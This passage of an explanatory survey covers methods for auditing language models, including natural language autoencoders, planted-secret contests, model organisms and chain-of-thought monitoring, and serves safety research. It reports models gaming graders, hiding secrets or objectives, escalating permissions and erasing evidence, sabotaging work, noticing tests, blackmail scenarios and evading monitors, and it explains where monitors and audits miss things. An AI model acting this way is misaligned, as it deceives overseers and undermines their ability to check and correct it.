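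The reconstructor typically missed the real activation by 22 degrees. Changing one claim in the description increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Reworded true descriptions therefore scored worse than false ones that kept nearly the same wording.

The experiment tested only one NLA on a small model, and usable comparisons remained for only 35 conversations. It also assumed that the original descriptions were true, although NLA descriptions often contain false claims. When the original claim was false, the comparison was between two false claims, and the result could only be near chance. The experiment altered claims that an auditor could check by reading the conversation. Denamganaï did not test claims about plans or intentions, where an auditor would need the tool most, and the reconstructor could do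 better or worse on those.

### Confabulation and its partial remedies

A confabulation is a specific false claim in a description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the text. The rate stayed roughly flat during training, even though reconstruction scores improved.

When a description is wrong, it typically gets the theme right but invents a detail. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims that recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

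Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading descriptions for their themes and confirming findings by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is least useful for the claims that most need confirming. By changing the plan, researchers can confirm that a model planned a rhyme. But making prompts more realistic can't settle whether a model secretly believes it is being tested, because a state that merely tracked artificial-looking text would respond in the same way.

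Bazzani and Mossing tried to remove the false claims by adding 50 rounds of training with an extra reward after normal training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This substantially improved accuracy on claims that the text could confirm, with little damage elsewhere.

Applying the same reward throughout training taught the verbalizer to be vague. One text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is unlikely to be wrong but not very informative.

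The remedy covers only claims that someone could check without the tool. The instructions to Claude included no reward or penalty for claims about the model's inner state. Greater accuracy about the text may make those claims more accurate too, but no experiment here shows that it does.

### Descriptions compared with the transcript

An auditor usually has the transcript, so a description is useful only if it adds information to the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has but cannot report. They chose blog posts by writers in three age groups, book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and English essays by people with nine native languages. They removed documents that gave the answer away. Qwen3-8B tried to name the writer's age group, period or native language, once from the text and once from descriptions of its own activations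 while it read the text. It did better from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried.

This is one of the clearest signs that an NLA can bring out latent knowledge. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when it read the text alone, so an auditor of a small model could skip the NLA and give the transcript to a stronger model. An auditor of the strongest available model doesn't have that option, and the experiment can't show how much an NLA would add in that case.

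Training NLAs for longer does not reliably make them more useful for audits. Every score in Bazzani and Mossing's main comparison rose over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. But by round 500, the NLAs had become worse at identifying a book's period and at naming the technique the model had used on a mathematics problem, even though reconstruction was still improving. A likely reason is that descriptions have limited space, so details that help the reconstructor leave less room for those that would help an auditor. A developer who picks the version with the best FVE may therefore pick a worse tool for audits.

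One test measured whether NLAs could identify the cause of a model's mistake. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model chose that wrong option, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether it would make the same mistake. The NLAs stopped improving on this test after the first 100 rounds, and no change to their design helped much.

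A model's activations may not contain the answer an auditor is looking for. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later experiment in which Adam Karvonen and other researchers tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, did not improve the predictions over using the transcript alone. Activations reflect the computation the model performed, and they may hold little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. An auditor can often find that out by running the other prompt.

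Denamganaï's analysis shows that if an auditor already has the transcript, an activation can help only with claims the transcript leaves open. Whether the model intends to mislead the user may be such a claim, unlike whether the user asked about trademarks. The tests above offer little ground truth for claims that the transcript leaves open.

### The bandwidth of a description

A description is also much smaller than the activation it describes. Torrielli and colleagues report that the NLAs Anthropic released for four open models write 130 tokens per activation on average and 150 at most. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes log₂ 150,000 ≈ 17.2 bits, so an average description carries at most:

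130 × 17.2 ≈ 2,200 bits

An activation in Qwen2.5-7B is a list of 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 57,344 bits, about 26 times the roughly 2,200 bits in a description of it in words. Both figures are upper limits, because readable English uses far fewer bits than its vocabulary allows, perhaps 1,000 for such a description, and the last digits of the activation's numbers are probably mostly noise.

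The FVE gives a fairer comparison. Suppose that the d numbers in an activation varied independently and by the same amount, each following a bell curve. Information theory then sets a minimum number of bits for rebuilding them to a given FVE:

bits ≥ (d/2) × log₂(1 / (1 − FVE))

For 3,584 numbers and an FVE of 0.7, the minimum is about 3,100 bits, more than the description can hold. Gemma 3 27B has longer activations, which would need even more bits, yet its NLA reached 0.71. The numbers in real activations must therefore vary together in common patterns that a short text can convey. The text does not convey the remaining 20% to 40% of the variation. Some of that is surely unimportant, but a rare detail that matters to an auditor would add very little to the FVE, so training does little to reward the verbalizer for mentioning it.

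The descriptions are short, but they quickly add up to more than a person can read. The table shows how long an average reader, at 238 words a minute, would take to read the descriptions for a single transcript of 5,000 tokens. NLAs for Claude models produce longer descriptions, of about 500 tokens each.

| Material | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The transcript itself | 3,750 | 16 minutes |
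| Every token, open-model NLA | 488,000 | 34 hours |
| Every token, Claude NLA | 1,875,000 | 131 hours |
| 5% of tokens, open-model NLA | 24,400 | 1.7 hours |
| One description per 64 tokens, open-model NLA | 7,700 | 32 minutes |

Another model could read and summarise the descriptions, but then the auditor has to trust that model too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to generate a description for every token when a transcript is longer than about 10,000 tokens.

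### Describing fewer tokens

One response is to describe the model's internal state at only the most promising tokens. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work in which descriptions at evenly spaced tokens mostly concerned the format of the nearby text, which makes such tokens a poor choice. They generated 4.7 million descriptions, one for every token in four collections of transcripts. Two collections contained attempts to hijack a model with hidden or hostile instructions, and the other two showed models lying or keeping a secret. Another model judged whether each description concerned the threat.

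The researchers then looked for a way to predict, using little compute, which tokens would give relevant descriptions. They tried 13 measurements of the model's computation, such as how surprising each token was. A simpler method used only a token's position and its part of the conversation, such as the user's message or the formatting just before the reply. It did better than the best of the 13 measurements in 12 of 14 cases. On three of the four collections, describing 5% of the tokens achieved 95.8% of the success rate of describing all of them.

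This saves a lot of work for an auditor who knows what to look for. But the method learned from tokens that a judge had already marked as relevant, and in each collection the threat appeared in a regular place. An unfamiliar threat has no marked examples and could appear anywhere in a transcript, including the 95% that the auditor skipped.

The other response is pooling, which averages the activations over a window of tokens and describes the average. Its effect depends on how widely the information is spread. If unrelated content points in a random direction at each token of a 64-token window, averaging shrinks it to about 1/√64, or one-eighth, of its size. A concept present at every token keeps its full strength and so stands out eight times more clearly, while one present at a single token shrinks to 1/64 and stands out only one-eighth as clearly.

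Bazzani and Mossing saw both effects. They gave Qwen3-8B office tasks it could not complete, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Signs of this appeared throughout the made-up passage, so wider windows revealed it more often until they extended beyond the passage. In secret-keeping models, the hidden words showed up mainly at the start of the reply, and pooling made them harder to find. Training an NLA on windows of up to 256 tokens reduced the loss but did not remove the trade-off. An auditor would have to choose the window before knowing how widely the important information was spread.

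### What the descriptions leave out

Some information may be impossible to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger, although other tools can detect it in the activations. If an NLA depends on the same ability to put internal states into words, it could miss the trigger too. They call this concern speculative, and their own audits still succeeded. NLA descriptions also don't show how a model arranges information or which procedure it follows. For example, a description might mention Tuesday without showing that the model places the days of the week in a circle.

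The choice of layer also matters, because an ordinary NLA reads only one, and a concept that is clear in an early layer may have faded by the layer the NLA reads. With six secret-keeping models, Bazzani and Mossing's NLA revealed the hidden word more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. An NLA given 28 layers at once did better on these cases and about as well or better on most other tests. It still had to rebuild only one layer, so training did not directly reward it for reporting what the others contained.

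All of these tools read only the knowledge that the text prompts the model to use. In the test with invented people, the oracle could state a person's favourite food only because someone had first given the target model that person's name. Prompting the model with each name on a list of a million and reading one 130-token description per name would take an auditor about three and a half working years, and would reveal nothing about anyone not on the list.

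## Contests to find planted secrets

Commercial models don't come with a list of their secrets and flaws to check an audit against, so researchers test audits on model organisms, which are models with a secret or flaw planted on purpose. One group plants it, and other people or AI agents try to find it without being told what it is.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic asked four teams of researchers to audit a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had a hidden objective. Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. The altered Claude did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not this helped the user.

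Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learned from made-up documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. In the second, the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The auditors had to find the common reason behind these odd habits.

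*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the planted secret. The three successful teams could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders and unusual prompts. The fourth team, which failed, could only exchange messages with the model. One failure can't show that access made the difference, since the fourth team may also have been less lucky. But the training data gave the other teams a big advantage, because it contained documents that spelled out the biases.

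### Automated auditors on the same model

People who have learned the answer can't repeat the contest, so Anthropic gave the same task to AI agents. According to an unofficial web summary of *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a "super-agent" that pooled the findings of several investigations succeeded in 42%. Repeating an audit helps. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 75% of the time, but someone would still have to recognise the right report among the ten.

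Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the made-up documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out. The first SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data.

For their own experiment in May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an SAE and an NLA on general text only. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditing agent because it had no knowledge of the original game. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then used the NLA to describe the model's activations throughout the reply. In some descriptions, the habit appeared as a known bias of reward models. Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to training data, which the researchers had not reliably seen with earlier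 tools. The SAE did not reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none that connected the chocolate to reward models.

This is an advance for auditors who can't search the training data, but two details made the task easier than a real audit. The NLA started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already held what the model had learned from the made-up documents. A developer could do the same with its own product, but an outside auditor would need access to the weights. The researchers also knew which layer to read, because earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. An NLA for a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about specific biases but never about reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try many layers.

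Agents that could search only the first-stage text, which included the made-up documents, did better than those that could search everything. The agents seemed to assume that bad behaviour comes from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched the data from those stages when they had it.

### Secrets that a model denies

Cywiński and colleagues set a narrower task than finding a hidden objective, which requires explaining a pattern of behaviour. Their task was to name one secret that a model uses but denies knowing. Besides the models that knew the user's gender, they trained two families of models. "Taboo" models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without ever writing it. "Side constraint" models followed an extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish, that appeared in the prompt in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits.

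The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for and could use several methods to find it. With prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the target model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the target continues. With user persona sampling, the target writes the user's next message, which can get around training that taught it to hide the secret only when writing as the assistant. The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words the target would output if it stopped there. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

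The table shows how well these methods worked when the prompts asked for the secret directly.

| Model family | Auditor's task | Prefilling and user persona | Logit lens and SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gender | One guess between two options | Over 90% | Better than the conversation alone |
| Side constraint | Five guesses at an instruction | Over 90% | Better than the conversation alone |
| Taboo | One guess at any word | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |

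The gender result is less impressive than the side-constraint result, because random guessing would be right half the time. The Taboo models' secret was hard to extract mainly because training had strongly suppressed one English word. The researchers succeeded notably more often when they combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language. An auditor who stopped after the English prompts would have missed a secret that a small change could reveal.

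Methods that read activations have trouble when a model is asked directly about its secret, because the model can refuse without using the secret, which then never appears in the activations. These methods helped more on ordinary requests, such as asking a Taboo model for a hint, where the model had to use the secret to respond.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test with 56 models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour either with chat transcripts that demonstrated it or with documents that described it. Many of the models confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method taught a model to imitate replies that revealed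 nothing, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. The researchers made one model for each combination of behaviour, planting method and secrecy training.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten predictions. It succeeded if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 toolkits, or 11,648 times in total. The table shows some of the results.

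| Toolkit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the chat format. The helper is another language model that writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results. None of the three leading toolkits needs access to activations or weights. Their advantage came from the helper, since the same methods did no better than chat when the agent used them on its own.

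The way the researchers planted a behaviour mattered about as much as the tools used to find it. Text completion with a helper found the behaviour about 85% of the time in models trained on documents, but only about 31% of the time in models trained on transcripts. A model that has learned from documents about itself will often continue a new document in the same way, so the method's top score partly reflects how well it suits that kind of training.

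Tools that read or change activations followed a similar pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, but lowered it by about 3.5 percentage points on models given the stricter secrecy training. On the hardest group, which was trained on transcripts and given the stricter secrecy training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

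Black-box tools may not keep their lead when the secrets are different. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another contest from 2025 in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly weak investigator, and a better one might learn more from long, noisy readings of activations.

### When a good tool does not help the auditor

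A tool can reveal the right evidence and still fail to improve an audit, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In one example, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. The auditing agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

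Agents also ignored useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, they never used it. Other tools distracted them. On models that agreed with users' mistakes, Petri's summaries helped the agent succeed in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But on models that withheld information to protect animals, the summaries reduced its successes from 60 runs to 37. In runs where the agent read the summaries, it asked the model roughly a third as many questions as with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test suspicions that came from Petri.

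Tools clearly helped in one case, where models were sceptical of AI regulation but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the agent found this in one of 16 runs on a model trained on documents. It succeeded in eight runs with an SAE and 14 with an activation oracle. The tools gave the agent a subject to ask about, and it then confirmed its suspicion with ordinary questions. Auditors should therefore judge a tool by whether it improves complete audits, because the quality of its output is a poor guide.

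### Traces that planting leaves behind

These contests are useful only if planted secrets resemble what models learn in ordinary training. Most model organisms, the models given planted secrets, are made by narrow fine-tuning, which is short extra training on a single subject. If every example is about baking cakes, the training doesn't penalize a model for leaning towards baking all the time. In 2025 Julian Minder and colleagues found traces of this bias. They compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, then amplified the average difference and added it back to the model. This often revealed what they had planted.

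Cywiński and colleagues had this problem in an early version of their experiment, in which methods that read activations looked unrealistically good. They fixed it by adding ten unrelated examples for every example that taught the secret. The results above come from the corrected models.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the tools' success depends on the training method. They used seven methods to train 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training so that most models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Differences in the tools' success would then come mainly from how the models had learned the quirk.

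Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The researchers then used distillation to pass each quirk to a different kind of model, training it only on the first model's replies. The success rate fell to 16.3% for these students, and to just 5.6% when the teacher had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The most realistic method added the quirk during one stage of a model's original training, and the oracles identified it 10.8% of the time. An auditor who had tested an oracle only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated its success rate on the harder ones.

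Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder for the oracle to find in two, easier in two and no different in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found that even a small amount of unrelated data made quirks harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (2026) advises against mixing in chat data. It also finds that measures of a model organism's realism are correlated with how easy the model is to audit, but does not show that realism causes the difference.

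Szablewski and colleagues studied models with only about a billion parameters, so their percentages may not apply to larger ones. A more general problem is that their best results usually came from comparing a model with its original version. Most commercial models have no clean version to compare with, because they learned their flaws along with everything else.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

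Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran ordinary user requests through open models and looked for surprising answers instead of planting secrets. For example, the input names "max" and "min" misled Gemma 3 27B about a short function that generates random numbers. The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

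Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to predict from a transcript whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in contests with planted secrets. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the resulting behaviour but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the cause only 0.6% of the time.

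This result is a reason not to assume that success with planted secrets will carry over to natural behaviour. But Karvonen and colleagues changed the task as well as the models. Their task was to predict the effect of an edit, which requires finding a cause, while most of the contests involve finding a hidden fact or habit. Their experiment therefore can't show how much of the tools' advantage disappeared because the behaviour wasn't planted.

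### Knowing that there is something to find

Contestants also start with information that real auditors lack. Cywiński and colleagues told their auditor what kind of secret to look for. In AuditBench every model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure how often an agent would report one in a model that has none. An audit can also succeed when nine of the agent's ten predictions are wrong.

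False alarms matter more when flawed models are rare. Suppose an audit catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If half the models are flawed, as they might be in a contest, 90% of the audit's warnings are correct, but if one model in 100 is flawed, only about 8% of them are correct.

In January 2026, Anthropic ran a game that included two ordinary models alongside three that sabotaged work inside the company, for example by deleting data. A human auditor working with an automated agent identified all three sabotaging models and cleared the other two. Flipping a coin for each model would have a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. The result is good evidence that the audit can catch open sabotage, but the researchers had not trained the models to hide their sabotage.

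### Measuring coverage with many planted items

Finding one planted secret says very little about coverage. Suppose an audit covers a share c of what a model has learned, and the planted item is as easy to find as anything else. The audit then finds it with probability c. If it finds all of n such items, the lowest value of c that fits the result with 95% confidence satisfies:

cⁿ = 0.05

For one item, c could be as low as 5%. For ten items the limit is 74%, and for 100 it is 97%.

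Few contests plant enough behaviours to give a precise estimate of the share an auditor would find. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reports that an agent running hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours. If those ten were a random sample of similar behaviours, the agent's true success rate on them could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The hidden-objective model had 47 trained habits, but auditors won by finding the reason behind them, so an agent could win while missing most of the habits. NLAs helped agents find the reason but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

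Error seeding, a method from software engineering, comes closer to measuring coverage. Engineers add known faults to a program before testing it. If testers find eight of the ten added faults and 40 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real faults too, so the program had about 50 real faults in total. This works only if the added faults are as hard to find as the real ones.

A developer could do the same with knowledge by planting 900 invented facts in a model's original training data. A third might appear 100 times each, a third 1,000 times and a third 10,000 times. At 70 tokens per appearance, the facts would take up about 233 million tokens, less than 0.001% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text. The wording of each fact should vary between appearances, because a model may be unable to state a fact it has seen in only one form. Each fact should concern a different subject,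 so that finding one does not lead auditors to the rest.

Before the audit, the developer would use the answer key to check which facts the model had learned, since auditors can't be said to have missed a fact the model never learned. The auditors would not know how many facts were planted or what they were about. Their report would need a length limit, or they could submit millions of the model's outputs that nobody had read. The table uses invented numbers to show what the results might look like.

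| Appearances in training | Facts learned | Facts recovered | Share recovered | Share of the model's real knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 60% |

The auditors recovered 394 of the 800 facts, or 49%. But rare facts make up most of this model's knowledge, so its coverage is much lower:

0.10 × 90% + 0.30 × 40% + 0.60 × 2% ≈ 22%

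The last column is the weakest part of the table, because nobody knows how much of a real model's knowledge is rare. The scores for each level would still be useful. With 300 facts, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so developers could compare two auditing methods and see the level at which each stops working.

Planting invented facts would test only how well a method finds facts. A fuller test would also plant skills, habits that appear only in certain situations, and conclusions that a model has to work out from clues in many documents, as in the experiment with the code-named city. Each kind needs its own score, because a method that finds facts well may miss habits entirely. The results would still apply only to the kinds of knowledge that someone thought to plant.

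## Audits of models in public use

Auditors of a commercial model must decide which dangers to test for, which conversations to inspect and whose interpretation to trust. Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report on the tests they and outside evaluators ran on the model before its release.

### Tests for dangerous knowledge

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's safety policy sets two danger levels for knowledge of biology and chemistry. A model reaches the High level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can do all the work without people.

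OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains how the company chose its questions. OpenAI assumed that a novice's main obstacle is a lack of laboratory skill, especially practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, so it used four sets of questions about how experiments work and why they fail. The table compares Astra's scores with thresholds based on human experts. The adjusted score counts every refusal as a correct answer.

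| Subject of the test | Questions | Expert threshold | Astra | Astra, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten know-how | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

After the adjustment, Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and as a precaution OpenAI treated it as High. The company thinks two of the tests may have become too easy to be informative. It also says studies of people working in real laboratories could still change the conclusion.

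These tests take a lot of expert work. For the last set, scientists wrote out 52 procedures they had used themselves and invented three realistic failures for each. A total of 67 experts took three of the tests to provide the human scores. The four sets contain only 646 questions. If each question took five hours to write, review and try out, all of them would take about 1.6 working years, while a person would need thousands of years to read everything a large model stores.

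Refusals make the scores hard to interpret. Astra's results on the 60 questions about unwritten know-how are consistent with 38 right answers, 16 full or partial refusals and 6 wrong answers. Counting refusals as failures gives 63%, and counting them as successes gives 90%. SecureBio, a non-profit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Whether Astra's ability really exceeds the 80% threshold depends on how many of the 16 refused questions it could have answered correctly.

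For sensitive topics in the Critical tests, OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which does not refuse. In four of these tests, the model had to predict the results of laboratory experiments, and the three new ones used unpublished data so that it could not recall the answers. Astra fell short of every threshold. But OpenAI says the thresholds for the new tests were hard to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

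In an older test, which OpenAI is now retiring, each problem listed five candidate proteins, exactly one of which worked. The instructions did not say how many worked, but some versions of the model inferred the number from a variable whose name included "single_true". OpenAI discovered this leak only by examining transcripts.

In cybersecurity, a computer can check whether an attack works. In one test, models must exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got full marks, but OpenAI warns that memory may have inflated the score. On one problem, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one that was already public, and used that instead.

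To separate memory from skill, OpenAI built another set from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded from its cyber tests as a whole that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Testing can prove that a model has a skill, for example when an attack works, but a low score does not rule the skill out. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since different prompts, more training or longer attempts might reveal more. The tests also cover only dangers that someone thought to list. OpenAI uses its biology tests as the indicator for chemistry because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model with unusual knowledge of chemical weapons but ordinary knowledge of biology could therefore stay below the thresholds.

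### Unexpected languages and a rigged calculator

Developers can also look inside a model for causes of behaviour they did not anticipate. Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 used activation oracles, attribution graphs, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words.

The audit's clearest success was tracing why early versions of Opus 4.6 answered some English messages in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five transcripts in which the model replied in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The NLA's descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the model began writing it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

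The signal appeared so early, and with so little in the text to explain it, that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not. This is strong evidence because the training data confirmed what the researchers could only suspect from the NLA's output. An outside auditor with the same tool but no access to the training data could not have confirmed it.

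Another case shows why auditors should not take a worrying description at face value. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. An attribution graph showed that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool and relied more on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

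### Awareness of tests and graders

Models that recognise a test may behave better than they would in ordinary use. To look for awareness of being tested that Opus 4.6 did not state, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and described the activation at each one. Another model judged the descriptions, and a transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test.

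On this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness of being tested in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Counting a transcript on the strength of one description makes the measure sensitive to errors. If a description wrongly refers to a test once in every 1,000 cases, the chance that at least one of 50 does so is:

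1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%

A result near 5% is therefore weak evidence alone. The steering results are more persuasive, because awareness rose when the researchers steered the model's activations towards the idea of being tested and fell when they steered them away from it. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being evaluated.

In the blackmail test, Claude learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it an opportunity to blackmail him. Claude sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. But the NLA measure detected this awareness in fewer transcripts than simply reading the text did, because it sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand.

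Suppose a response has 3,000 tokens and the model's suspicion takes up 30 of them, or 1%. The chance that 50 random tokens miss all 30 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. By the rule of three, an auditor would need to sample about 300 tokens for a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling more would not have solved the whole problem, because the descriptions did not mention the suspicion even at tokens right next to where it was written. The tool may have read the wrong layer or left the suspicion out, and the researchers do not yet understand how the two measures are related.

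NLAs also turned up apparent reasoning about graders, the people or programs that score a model's work. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. According to the NLA descriptions, the model regarded the line as a way to mislead a grader, though it wrote none of this reasoning down.

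Bazzani and Mossing mention two similar findings. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply had mentioned.

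These readings could be confabulations, but one experiment gives some causal support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of a single token, using the same method as in the rhyming experiment, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This shows that Opus 4.6 can act on a reward it does not mention, but it does not show that the reading of Mythos Preview's motives was correct.

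A blogger's summary, *Claude Mythos alignment welfare system card* (2026), reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of behavioural test transcripts. According to the summary, Anthropic judged this share low enough, together with other evidence, to remain confident in the results.

Anthropic rated Opus 4.8's overall alignment risk "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted in the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*. The post adds that one set of measurements found more written awareness of being tested than in recent models, while tests with the automated tester Petri found less, and that Anthropic believed the Petri result was wrong. Another post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family as Opus 4.8,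 so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This is a reasonable argument for less confidence in the rating, but it is not evidence that the model is unsafe.

### When a model writes down less of its reasoning

Reading activations is difficult, so auditors often rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. A second AI system, called a monitor, can read this text for signs of misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that auditors therefore need methods beyond the chain of thought.

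In OpenAI's tests, a monitor read a model's chain of thought and answered a question about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor's score is the share of cases with the behavior that it catches, multiplied by the share of cases without the behavior that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

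Monitors scored lower on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often left out the evidence and were sometimes empty. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, but not in every test. In one set of health questions, a planned change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification.

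Astra writes out less of its reasoning partly because it can do more without writing. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra and Sol on maths problems with no written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though the institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute also found that Astra followed instructions about how to word its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI instructed it to hide misconduct.

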